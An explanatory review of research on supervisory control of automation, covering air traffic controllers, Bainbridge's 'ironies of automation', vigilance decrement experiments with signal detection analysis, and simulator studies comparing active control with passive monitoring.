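# From Active Controller to Supervisor of Automated Systems: Effects on Attention, Motivation and Teamwork

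## What changes when an operator becomes a supervisor

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and occasionally intervenes, while the system runs the process. Airline pilots do this when the autopilot flies the aircraft, as do operators of power stations, chemical plants and unmanned vehicles and, more recently, programmers who hand whole tasks to AI agents. In many of these jobs, people used to do the machine's work by hand. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have spent about half a century studying how this change affects attention, skill and motivation. A related question is what people lose or gain when a machine takes over a colleague's part of the work.

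### A sector with two controllers

Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors, and many sectors have a team of two. According to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), one controller monitors the radar and talks to the aircraft while the other handles flight data. The second controller also makes complicated keyboard entries, amends flight plans and coordinates with other controllers, according to the magazine *Flying*. This section calls the first the radar controller and the second the planner, who works out how aircraft about to enter the sector will fit among those already there. In a hypothetical case, the facility installs software to do the planner's work and moves the planner elsewhere.

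Before the software arrives, both controllers are in active control, meaning they make the decisions and carry them out, with or without tools. Neither of them operates an aircraft directly. The National Research Council panel acknowledges this and notes that controllers already supervise in a sense, with the pilot in the role a computer has in an automated plant. But the problems with automation start when the subordinate is a machine, so it helps to reserve the word "supervisor" for a person who oversees a machine.

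Passive monitoring is watching a process for problems without the task or authority to steer it. For example, a trainee monitors passively when they sit behind two air traffic controllers and may only call out if two aircraft look too close together.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined supervisory control in 1992 as an arrangement in which human operators are "intermittently programming and continuously receiving information from a computer" that closes a control loop of its own (quoted in Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*). That is, the computer measures the process, acts on it and measures again without waiting for the person. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), Sheridan and Hennessy also allowed a looser sense, in which the computer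 only digests data for display or turns a broad command into detailed actions. They warned that the two kinds can look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts through the computer either way. The term comes from the office, where a boss gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed action and report back in summary.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five functions. In the sector, once the software has arrived, they would look like this:

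- Planning: the radar controller decides what the software should aim for, say that arrivals from the north go first and that nobody crosses a closed military area.
- Instructing: she enters those aims.
- Monitoring: she watches the plans that come out and makes small adjustments while the software keeps running.
- Intervening: she breaks into the automatic process, to stop it or to handle a flight herself.
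- Learning: she notes what went wrong and sets better aims next time.

Monitoring and adjusting follow each other within moments, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning informs planning over the longest interval. The list of steps is not fixed. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) made discovering a failure a separate step, which seems right for the sector because noticing that a plan has gone wrong and repairing it are different tasks, and a person can fail at either.

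The cycle also applies well beyond control rooms. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced software developers work with AI coding agents on their own projects, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers derived seven stages from the diagrams: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (turning guidance that developers keep repeating into something reusable). The stages resemble Sheridan's framework partly because the researchers had explained it to the developers before they drew. The differences are more informative, and one is that waiting became a separate stage. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the more automated a process is, the less anyone can monitor it without cancelling the autonomy that made automation attractive.

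### How much the machine does

The National Research Council panel defines automation as a device or system that partly or fully does something a person used to do. It reproduces Sheridan's ten-level scale of how far automation can go. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2, 3 and 4 it offers all the options, a few of them, or one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. From level 7 up it acts first, then always reports (7), reports on request (8) or reports when its program calls for it (9). At level 10 it ignores the person.

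The planning software could operate at almost any level on this scale. At level 4, the radar controller reads a proposed plan and enters it herself if she likes it. At level 5, she presses a button to approve the plan, and the software carries it out. At level 7, the software carries out the plan and then informs her. These are very different jobs, though all three might be marketed as "decision support".

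A system can be highly automatic in one respect and manual in another, which a single level of automation can't show. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) therefore uses separate scales for gathering information, choosing an action and carrying it out. The panel wanted riskier and less predictable choices to stay at lower levels of automation. Handing an aircraft to the next sector has a predictable result, but if software sends a clearance straight to the cockpit, the pilot may be unable to comply.

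Mental workload is how much of someone's mental capacity a task takes up. Automation often lowers it, but not evenly. The National Research Council panel reports that flight management computers generally save pilots work, but that a late change of runway forces the crew to reprogram them during the final approach. The radar controller could have the same problem when a thunderstorm closes a route, because she would have to give the software new goals just when every pilot wants to talk to her.

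Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in the process, what it means and what will happen next. Controllers call this "having the picture". The panel gives several reasons why automation can erode it. One that applies directly to the sector is that people remember a change better when they made it themselves than when they watched something else make it. The panel also cites a 1980 study in which controllers lost some of their mental picture when they relied on computer-generated solutions to traffic conflicts under high workload and time pressure.

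### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the classic case for worrying about automation in the five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper mainly discusses chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

She argues that the designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and therefore automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, which were not chosen because people are good at them and may come with little support. In the sector, the software would handle the routine crossings, and the radar controller would handle the thunderstorm, the aircraft with a sick passenger and the pilot whose radio has failed.

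Bainbridge identifies two general duties that automation leaves to the operator. The operator must monitor whether the automatic system is working, and must take over or call someone more experienced when it is not.

People are poorly suited to taking over from automation because supervising it doesn't exercise the abilities they need for manual control. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine points of timing, so a formerly expert operator may be a beginner again after years of monitoring, and may make the process swing back and forth around its target. Knowledge also suffers, because people retrieve what they use often and learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment they take over. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their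 shift to get a feel for this, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do so. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Bainbridge cites laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

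When a company installs a computer because it decides faster, and on more factors, than a person can, even an alert supervisor cannot check its decisions as they are made, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is unclear on what grounds the supervisor should approve it. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". A radar controller who approves a plan for thirty aircraft in ten seconds is in much the same position, unless the plan is simple enough for her to rework in her head, in which case she had little need for the software.

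Bainbridge describes the supervisor's job as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility demands. She knew of one plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

Bainbridge's argument rests on a handful of studies and one anecdote, and some parts have held up better than others. She notes some of its limits. Nobody needs to take over in a hurry when a plant can shut down cheaply and safely, and operators get plenty of practice when alarms are frequent. The problem is worst in the most reliable systems, which may need the most spending on training because operators seldom have to step in.

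For a long time, little evidence supported the claim that operators' manual skills fade under automation, though it sounds like the most obvious of the changes. Instructors at United Airlines noticed that first officers from the DC-10 failed more often than expected when they retrained as captains on the less automated Boeing 727, and the failures fell after the airline advised extra manual flying beforehand. Yet in 1997 the National Research Council panel still found no objective evidence, from laboratory or field, that long use of automation lowers the manual performance of pilots or controllers.

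In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that real conditions never quite match what designers imagined, and that people fill the gap by adapting. They therefore object to engineers treating variation in how people do a job as a defect to remove. If they are right, the tasks that automation leaves to people are a permanent part of any complex system, and more automation will not eliminate them.

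### What passes between the two controllers

Bainbridge's operator is more or less alone with the machine. The planner's departure raises the issue of team exchange, which her argument barely touches. Team exchange is everything colleagues pass to each other at work, from information and cross-checks to help, teaching and company. The National Research Council panel lists loss of team cooperation among the possible drawbacks of automation, along with better-known ones such as overtrust and reduced situation awareness. Whether the loss is serious depends on the kind of exchange.

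Of what the planner used to communicate, software preserves facts best. The planner used to tell the controller that the next sector would accept a flight only at a lower altitude; software can show this on the screen until the controller needs it. The 1998 National Research Council panel thought controllers solve problems very well when information is accurate and lasting, which favours the screen over a spoken remark. But the controller loses the planner's sense of timing and the glance that confirmed the message had been understood. Even modest automation may have weakened teamwork. Earlier computer displays gave controllers details that they had previously told each other aloud, and the 1997 National Research Council panel suspected that this made them see the job as more individual, though it offered no measurements to support this.

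Cross-checking also changes when software replaces a teammate. A planner who overhears a pilot read back the wrong altitude can alert the radar controller, and she can catch the planner's mistakes in turn. Software might compare her instructions with its plan, if its designers connected it to the radio or her keyboard, but it has no independent view of the plan itself. If she has already approved a bad plan, the software checks her instructions against the same mistake, and there is no second person to notice it.

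When software replaces the planner in air traffic control, some of the help a planner gave becomes permanent, because planning no longer takes up anyone's time. Unplanned help is harder to replace. A human planner can hear the strain in a colleague's voice and start taking the phone calls before she asks. Software can count aircraft and warn that the number is high, but that is a cruder signal. Another controller could still join her when traffic builds, as controllers do now, but would not have spent the last hour following the same traffic.

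Training may decline too slowly for anyone to notice. New controllers qualify mostly through on-the-job training, according to the National Research Council. Without the planner's seat, trainees lose a place to practise planning beside someone who can explain it. Software could be built to display the reasons for each plan, but trainees learn less from reading reasons than from seeing their own plans fail. The first generation of radar controllers would cope because they have all worked as planners. Bainbridge feared the same decline in industrial plants, where former manual operators were "riding on their skills" and their successors would lack those skills.

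No specification mentions ordinary talk, such as complaints about the roster, jokes at four in the morning, or a remark that something about a flight looks funny. In the example this talk stops, because planning software does not converse. In *Automation*, an undated essay, Sheridan lists desocialization among the ways automation alienates people from their work, along with deskilling and a sense of not being productive, but he does not say how much each matters.

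### Three changes that arrive together

The radar controller's job has now changed in three ways at once. She has less hands-on control, because she approves plans that she and a colleague used to make. She may spend longer stretches passively watching, particularly when traffic is light. She also has one fewer human colleague. Each of these changes can happen without the others, though all three are easily grouped together as automation.

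If the planner stays and approves the software's plans, hands-on control decreases, but nobody loses a colleague. If a shift manager merges the two positions on a quiet evening without adding software, the remaining controller loses a colleague and has more to do by hand. A controller with only two aircraft in a fully manual sector can spend hours watching even though nothing is automated.

Managers often merge two positions into one, partly to fight boredom, since one busy person is less bored than two idle ones. The National Research Council cites a Canadian analysis of 142 operational irregularities, more than a quarter of which occurred where one person was covering both positions. That share is worrying, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how much of their working time controllers spend in merged positions. Managers also merge positions when traffic is light, so the effects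 of working alone and of light traffic cannot be separated in this count.

Experiments can separate these changes, usually by varying one and fixing the rest. Mkrtchyan and colleagues had nine students each supervise four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours at a time, seated in groups of three and free to chat. The task required them to be busy 2.1 per cent of the time, but they were busy 14.6 per cent of it, largely because they gave the vehicles extra tasks that the mission did not need. The study is useful evidence about supervisors on a long, quiet shift who have the authority to act. It does not show what the students would have done with manual control of the vehicles, or what it would have been like to sit there alone, because it tested neither condition.

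In the classic vigilance experiments, one person watches a display and has nothing to control, so the results are evidence about passive monitoring. A controller who must approve a plan every two minutes is doing a different task and may tire of it for different reasons. A study that replaces a teammate with software may leave the participant's own hands-on work unchanged. Applying a result from one of these settings to another requires an extra assumption each time, for instance that approving plans is as dull as watching a blank screen, or that a colleague who only chats helps as much as one who checks the work.

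## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. The observers had long training and obvious reasons to pay attention, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. According to the National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth began the first systematic experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals over a long period. Most later research concerns passive monitoring.

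### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a radar shift. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes his apparatus as a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface, one step every second, like the second hand of a clock without numbers. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred steps, and the participant had to report each skip.

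The skip is easy to see for anyone paying attention, but accuracy still fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then more slowly until the end. This decline is called the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also tried several variations. Some participants watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and watched again, and the break fully restored their performance. Others watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone, and the waiting made their overall performance worse. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detections then rose sharply. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. They knew to expect more signals in the zone, but this did not change their performance.

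Shalev concludes that people cannot keep up performance over long periods. The telephone result is hard to reconcile with this conclusion, because those participants had already watched for an hour and improved without any rest.

### When the decline starts and what makes it worse

In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) combined the results of 37 studies. For signals that stayed still, such as a spot of light, he found that the loss in detection was small, came on quickly and was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. He was scathing about the data. No study met his original standards, so he relaxed them to have something to analyse. Participants had usually had little practice, often with signals much more frequent than in the test. Many researchers also averaged detections over 10 to 30 minutes,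 which blurs the steepest part of the decline.

According to later estimates, at least half of the final loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. The loss comes sooner when signals are harder to detect. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which participants watch a series of pictures and try to spot the ones shown for longer. Nine out of ten pictures appear for 800 milliseconds and the rest for 1,120. Participants begin to miss more of the longer ones within three minutes.

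The smooth curve is also partly a product of averaging. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow it.

Watching for rare signals is reliably harder when events come faster or at irregular intervals. The effect of event rate, the number of things per minute a person has to inspect whether or not they are signals, is the best established. At a faster rate people miss more signals, and their performance usually drops more steeply over time. This holds even when researchers keep the proportion of events that are signals the same. Irregular intervals are probably harder because a regular rhythm lets people rest between events.

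Faint or brief signals are also harder to detect. People detect more signals when each one lasts longer, up to about four seconds. In one experiment, researchers abruptly made all the sounds in a listening task louder halfway through, and participants detected more signals for the rest of the session.

The third feature is memory load. A participant who has to find the odd disc in a row of six can compare the discs on the screen. If the discs appear one at a time and the participant has to say whether each is slightly larger than usual, they must remember the usual size. Performance on tasks that rely on memory in this way declines more when events speed up or become irregular.

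The National Research Council's *Workload and Vigilance* (1997) describes a two-hour experiment by Thackray and Touchstone that shows how much the type of signal matters in a task closer to a real job. University students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated air traffic control display. When a transponder failed, the aircraft's altitude readout changed to "XXX". The students caught every failure, in about nine seconds on average, and hardly slowed down over the session. They also had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. They missed about 4 per cent of these cases in the first hour and 13 per cent in the second, and the time they took to notice the others rose from about 19 seconds to 28. Finding two matching altitudes requires reading one number, remembering it and comparing it with others, whereas "XXX" can be spotted at a glance.

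Giving people more displays or other sources to monitor has had contradictory effects. In one well-known study, the performance of participants monitoring three displays declined from the first signal onward. In other studies, people who watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours showed little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. The National Academies Press chapter calls the problem perplexing. The problem matters for real supervisors because they usually watch many things at once.

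### Failing to see and declining to report

A participant can miss a signal because they couldn't tell it apart from the other stimuli, or because it seemed slightly unusual but they decided not to report it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting detections alone. In the early 1960s, they began applying signal detection theory to vigilance. This method separates the two cases by also counting how often participants report a signal that wasn't there.

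A correct report is a hit, and a report of a signal that wasn't there is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each event gives the observer some evidence for a signal, and that the amount varies from event to event. The evidence from ordinary events has a bell-shaped distribution. The evidence from signals is higher on average, but the two distributions overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

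Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two spreads, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the observer's threshold relative to the point midway between the averages. At zero the observer leans neither way, and a positive value means reluctance to report. If H is the proportion of signals the observer reports and F the proportion of ordinary events they wrongly report, then:

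d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the average, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The formulas assume that both spreads are normal and equally wide.

Suppose that a participant starts a watch with 85 per cent hits and 2 per cent false alarms, and ends it with 70 per cent hits and 0.5 per cent false alarms. Sensitivity (d′) is practically unchanged, at 1.04 + 2.05 = 3.09 at the start and 0.52 + 2.58 = 3.10 at the end, but the criterion has risen from 0.51 to 1.03. The participant sees the signals as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them. Looking only at the hits, one could mistake this reluctance for a failure to see the signals.

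The same fall in hits could come about in other ways:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 2% | 3.09 | 0.51 |
| More reluctant, sees as well as before | 70% | 0.5% | 3.10 | 1.03 |
| Sees worse, equally willing to report | 70% | 6.2% | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| Unchanged, but inattentive 18% of the time | 70% | 1.65% | 2.66 | 0.80 |

The participant in the last row judges exactly as before when attending, but is distracted nearly a fifth of the time and reports nothing during those lapses. The formulas wrongly treat the lapses as a mixture of worse sight and more caution.

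A stricter criterion may even be sensible. Participants who practise with frequent signals start the real watch expecting too many, so it is reasonable for them to report signals less often as they learn the true rate. Craig's (1978) analysis of 30 studies supported this account, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). Where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as on a submarine patrol, the same adjustment could be disastrous.

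### How much of the decline is real loss of sight

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people become less sensitive to signals during a watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became stricter about reporting signals but stayed equally sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. One possible reason for the difference is that Mackworth and Taylor's participants had to respond every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's had to respond about once a minute or less often.

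In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tested whether speed and memory load together explained the difference. Participants listened to sounds at 15 or 30 per minute. Some had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise, which puts little load on memory. Others had to detect when a repeated tone was slightly louder than usual. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions over 45 minutes, so participants became stricter about reporting a signal. Sensitivity fell only among those comparing loudness at the fast rate.

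The evidence soon went against this rule. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 conditions from 42 later studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. The largest average loss was for slow tasks with little memory load, where Parasuraman's rule predicted none, but only seven conditions were of that kind.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses were artefacts. Participants in modern vigilance tasks make almost no false alarms, even at the start, so when they become more reluctant to respond, only their hits can fall noticeably. If the participant above had made no false alarms, the drop from 85 to 70 per cent hits would lower d′ by 0.51, even if only reluctance had changed. Skinner and Giesbrecht make the same criticism of the classic tasks. The diagnosis can also depend on very few responses. With 200 ordinary events in each period,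 a fall in the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent is a fall from four false alarms to one.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested the idea by having people watch a stream of words for four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words were all everyday objects, while for the second group, some were creatures without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. When the researchers used all the words in the calculation, sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups. When they used only the targets and the creatures without four legs, sensitivity did not fall, although people still became stricter about reporting a target.

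That is good evidence that the artefact exists, but weaker evidence about the vigilance literature as a whole, because recognising a word like "horse" is very different from spotting a faint flash. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected that the argument ignored large parts of the research. Klein and Feltmate agree, and point out that the critique was aimed at short modern tasks.

McCarley and Yamani (2021) measured how often people reported signals of various strengths early and late in the task, which can separate the three explanations. Someone who lapses will miss even obvious signals, someone who has become stricter will need a stronger signal before reporting it, and someone who has lost sensitivity will distinguish less sharply between weak and strong signals. McCarley and Yamani found evidence for all three. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a larger set of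 data, the evidence pointed to lapses instead of lost sensitivity. In a review, Hemmerich and colleagues report that follow-up studies have found only stricter criteria and lapses to be robust. Two of the review's four authors also worked on the reanalysis, so the review is not independent of it.

People almost always become stricter during a watch about what they report as a signal, and lapses seem to be a regular part of the decline. The evidence for a true loss of sensitivity is strongest when signals are fast, faint or memory-heavy, but nobody has established the size of the loss with methods that rule out the artefacts. Klein and Feltmate think researchers aren't justified in rejecting such a loss in all cases, and want them to repeat the older comparisons of task types with better measures.

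### Three explanations of the decline

*Exhausted resources.* One explanation is that watching uses up some limited mental capacity faster than the person can replenish it. The best evidence is that more demanding watches produce steeper declines. Lack of sleep, which should reduce that capacity from the start, also makes performance worse. The hardest finding to explain is that people sometimes do better when the task is made more varied or engaging, even though they then have more to process. Mackworth's telephone call is also a problem, since encouragement doesn't obviously restore a depleted capacity. It is also unclear what the resource is. One suggestion is the glucose available to active neurons, but the evidence that its depletion causes the decline is weak.

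Other researchers say that a monotonous watch gives the mind too little to do, so attention drifts to unrelated thoughts. In support, people have performed worse on an undemanding watch than when they also had a second task, and they report more off-task thoughts as time passes. The main difficulty for this explanation is that a faster stream of events usually makes performance decline more steeply, even though it gives people more to do and should keep their minds from wandering.

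The opportunity-cost account says that people put in less effort as a watch goes on because the task comes to seem less worthwhile. They continually weigh its value, not necessarily consciously, against other things they could be doing or thinking about. Rewards during a watch do improve performance, as this account predicts, but only briefly, even though a continuing reward should have a continuing effect. The radar crews over Biscay are also difficult for the account to explain, because it is hard to think of a watch with more at stake. The theory is also hard to refute, since a hidden calculation of costs and benefits could be made to fit most results.

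Some theories combine these ideas. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed that mental capacity stays constant, that mind wandering is the default, and that the control that keeps attention on the task weakens over time. Hemmerich and colleagues note that researchers have not tested this extensively, and that the correlation between the decline in control and the decline in detection is small. Another idea is that performance holds up best at a medium level of demand. One study found a decline under low and high mental load but not under medium load. A later study did not reproduce this result.

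In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) compared three explanations for declining attention in a task more like driving. Across two experiments, 123 people followed a moving target in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes while responding to certain signals and ignoring others. The researchers expected exhausted mental resources to cause declines when signals came quickly, too little stimulation to cause them when signals came slowly, and withdrawn effort to make one task improve while the other got worse. The declines differed between measures and between fast and slow signals, and the researchers concluded that all three explanations had some support.

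Klein and Feltmate likewise expect no single explanation to be enough, because several causes may act together, to different degrees in each task. That is probably true, but it rules out none of the theories. Teichner had already complained in 1972 that all the theories could account for the declining curve, which he took as a sign of how poorly it was understood.

### Boredom, strain and missed signals

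People find these watches unpleasant. In a 1977 experiment by Thackray and colleagues, participants who monitored simulated radar for an hour felt more bored, strained, irritated and tired than before, and less attentive. In another study, fatigue ratings rose 120 per cent in 40 minutes.

It is less obvious whether the watches are also hard work. Researchers have often measured the workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance. Participants score vigilance tasks near the top of the scale, generally above mental arithmetic and grammatical reasoning. Ratings rise when signals are fainter or events come faster. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) presents one side of the debate.

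The high workload scores come mainly from mental demand and frustration. A dull, pointless task could raise frustration without being difficult, but the National Research Council describes a study by Warm and colleagues that supports the view that these tasks are hard work. Participants watching a simulated air traffic display got advance notice of conflicts between aircraft. This left them with less to do, which should have bored them more, but they rated the workload lower.

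The physiological evidence is also mixed. In a three-hour study, Frankenhaeuser and colleagues found raised levels of the stress hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline during both a dull watch and a busy task with buttons, levers and pedals. But in *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement*, people searched displays for a target, and their responses slowed after 30 minutes while their heart rate fell. Changes in heart rhythm also suggested that they were relaxing, and their own accounts fitted boredom better than high mental effort.

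In *Boredom and monotony as a consequence of automation*, Thackray (1980) reviewed laboratory and field studies and found no evidence that boredom or monotony alone produces stress. He suggested that monotony might do so when combined with a need to stay highly alert, as with air traffic controllers who have little to do but cannot relax because they don't quite trust an automated system.

Boredom rises during a watch while detections fall, but fatigue and hunger rise too, so this pattern alone doesn't show that boredom causes the misses. To show that boredom predicts misses, researchers would need to find that people who are more bored miss more, and that this isn't simply because boredom and errors both increase with time. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1975), in *Physiological, subjective, and performance correlates of reported boredom and monotony*, came closer by comparing reported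 boredom with the performance of 45 men on a one-hour simulated radar task. However, they asked the men to respond as fast as possible to infrequent changes, so the study mainly provides evidence about slow responses rather than misses.

Other results suggest that boredom alone is a weak predictor of what a supervisor will miss. The students in the 16-aircraft experiment were presumably equally bored whichever signal came next, yet in the second hour they caught every transponder failure and missed 13 per cent of the matching altitudes. In another experiment, people detected more signals when given whiffs of peppermint-scented air, but did not find the task less stressful or less demanding. A supervisor's boredom may still be a reason for concern about morale.

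### Whether the laboratory creates the decline

The human factors researcher Peter Hancock has made a more basic objection to these experiments. He argues that they cause the decline in attention known as the vigilance decrement, because they make people watch something that does not interest them, at a pace they did not choose. He calls the decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment.

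Some evidence supports his view. People do better when they control the pace of events. A study of mammogram screening, a repetitive search with very high stakes, found no decline in sensitivity. In 1997 the National Research Council reported no evidence that air traffic controllers' vigilance declined significantly within their normal two-hour limit at a position.

Pigeau and colleagues found more mixed results when they studied 16 experienced North American air defence operators at their real consoles. The operators became slower to notice aircraft as time went on, but only on the night shift, with one size of sector, and for aircraft without transponders. A decrement can therefore occur among professionals using real equipment, but it was much less widespread than laboratory results would suggest.

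Hemmerich and colleagues reply to Hancock that drivers of automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time, as do people in surveillance and military monitoring tasks. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty, for example, became slower to notice pop-up targets. This shows that the decline isn't confined to clocks and flashing lights. It doesn't fully answer Hancock, because somebody imposed the watch on those soldiers too. But if imposition is the cause, the decline should appear wherever people must monitor something they would not choose to look at, including in many supervisory jobs.

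Jumping spiders also respond less as a task goes on, in a curve much like the human one, and caffeine reduces the effect. Resentment of the experimenter seems unlikely in spiders, so a purely social explanation of the decline is harder to believe.

The main advantage of laboratory experiments is that the experimenter knows when every signal occurred. They can count misses exactly, change one feature at a time and assign people to conditions at random, so the findings on event rate and signal strength are fairly secure. The main disadvantage is that the signals are far more common than most real failures. Mackworth's pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, while a supervisor of a reliable system may wait months for a failure. Participants are often students, a miss usually has no consequences for them, and sessions are mostly shorter than the four hours of some simulator studies.

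The National Research Council also notes that air traffic controllers rarely have trouble detecting a signal on a modern display. More often they see something unusual and are slow to understand it, and the clock test doesn't measure that.

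## Simulator experiments comparing control with monitoring

Simulators can show what changes when someone who used to do a job starts watching it instead, because researchers can run the same traffic or the same road twice and change only the person's role. A clock test cannot show this because it gives people nothing to control. The usual fear is that people who only watch fall out of the loop, meaning they lose track of what the system is doing and are slow to take over.

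### The same traffic, controlled or watched

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed Free Flight, a scheme in which pilots would keep their own aircraft apart and controllers would mostly monitor. In 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman tested how this would affect controllers. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026) summarizes their paper.

Fourteen certified controllers each worked in four simulator conditions, either controlling or monitoring traffic that averaged either 11 or 17 aircraft. Both roles used the same two traffic scenarios, with the sector boundaries, routes and call signs changed, so that neither role had easier conflicts. When controlling, they had to spot aircraft heading into conflict and issue clearances to separate them, while when monitoring they only had to click a button to report a conflict.

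Participants flagged a conflict an average of 251 seconds ahead when they controlled the traffic and 197 seconds ahead when they monitored it. The delay came from heavy traffic, where they flagged conflicts about 118 seconds later as monitors. In moderate traffic, monitoring caused no delay. These figures are reasonably consistent, since the delays at the two densities average 59 seconds, close to the overall gap of 54. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each would get about 30 nautical miles closer in two minutes.

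The measure records when a controller clicked or acted, which is not exactly when they noticed the conflict. A monitor loses little by waiting until a conflict is certain, whereas a controller who must resolve it has good reason to start early. Part of the delay could therefore be reluctance to report, like the stricter criterion people adopt during a long watch. But reluctance should have shown up in moderate traffic too, and it didn't, so it probably doesn't explain the whole delay.

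The controllers' role made no significant difference to how many conflicts they missed, but traffic did. They missed 15 per cent in moderate traffic and 65 per cent in heavy traffic, which is surprisingly high for certified controllers in either role. This may be partly because the simulated airspace lacked the route structure they were used to. If Metzger and Parasuraman timed only the conflicts that controllers detected, the two-minute delay applies to about a third of the conflicts in heavy traffic.

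Controllers remembered little about the aircraft in either role. They recalled 17 per cent of altitudes when controlling and 6 per cent when monitoring, but this difference was only marginally significant. They recalled under 30 per cent of positions in both roles. Heavy traffic raised their mental workload, but monitoring did not lower it. Metzger and Parasuraman suggest that traffic is easier to follow under active control, but that controllers then have the extra job of resolving conflicts, so the two effects cancel out. Workload may also have been too high throughout for a difference to show.

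*Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999), an earlier study for the Federal Aviation Administration, found a different effect on workload. Controllers worked four half-hour scenarios and rated their workload lower when they were monitoring. Their situation awareness was also lower, and it fell further as traffic increased, but they thought it was the same in both roles. If this holds more widely, supervisors' own reports are a poor measure of their situation awareness.

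Metzger and Parasuraman treated monitoring aircraft whose pilots keep their own separation as equivalent to monitoring a highly automated system, because the controller no longer makes the decisions in either case. They did not test this, and controllers may well trust a crew differently from a computer. The controllers who monitored also never had to take over. The experiment is good evidence that they notice problems later in heavy traffic, but it doesn't show how well they would have handled a conflict they found late.

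### Taking over after a failure

*The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tests how people recover when automation fails. Participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules, and kept different amounts of control. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions.

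Endsley and Kiris list several possible reasons for the lower awareness. Operators may lose their skills, tire of watching, or become complacent, checking the system less than its reliability warrants. They may also get different feedback from the process, or take in information passively instead of working with it. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift to passive processing was the most likely reason. Their experiment could not test Bainbridge's warning about the loss of skill over years of monitoring, because a laboratory session is too short for people to forget how to navigate.

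People who kept some control lost less awareness than those who handed over the whole decision. To examine which parts of a task people need to keep, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divided a task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people ran a complex simulated control task while the computer took over different combinations of these functions, and the automation failed several times.

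Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it was working. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. When the computer chose among the options, workload was lower and situation awareness was higher, but performance barely improved. Having the person and the computer generate options together worked less well than having either do it alone.

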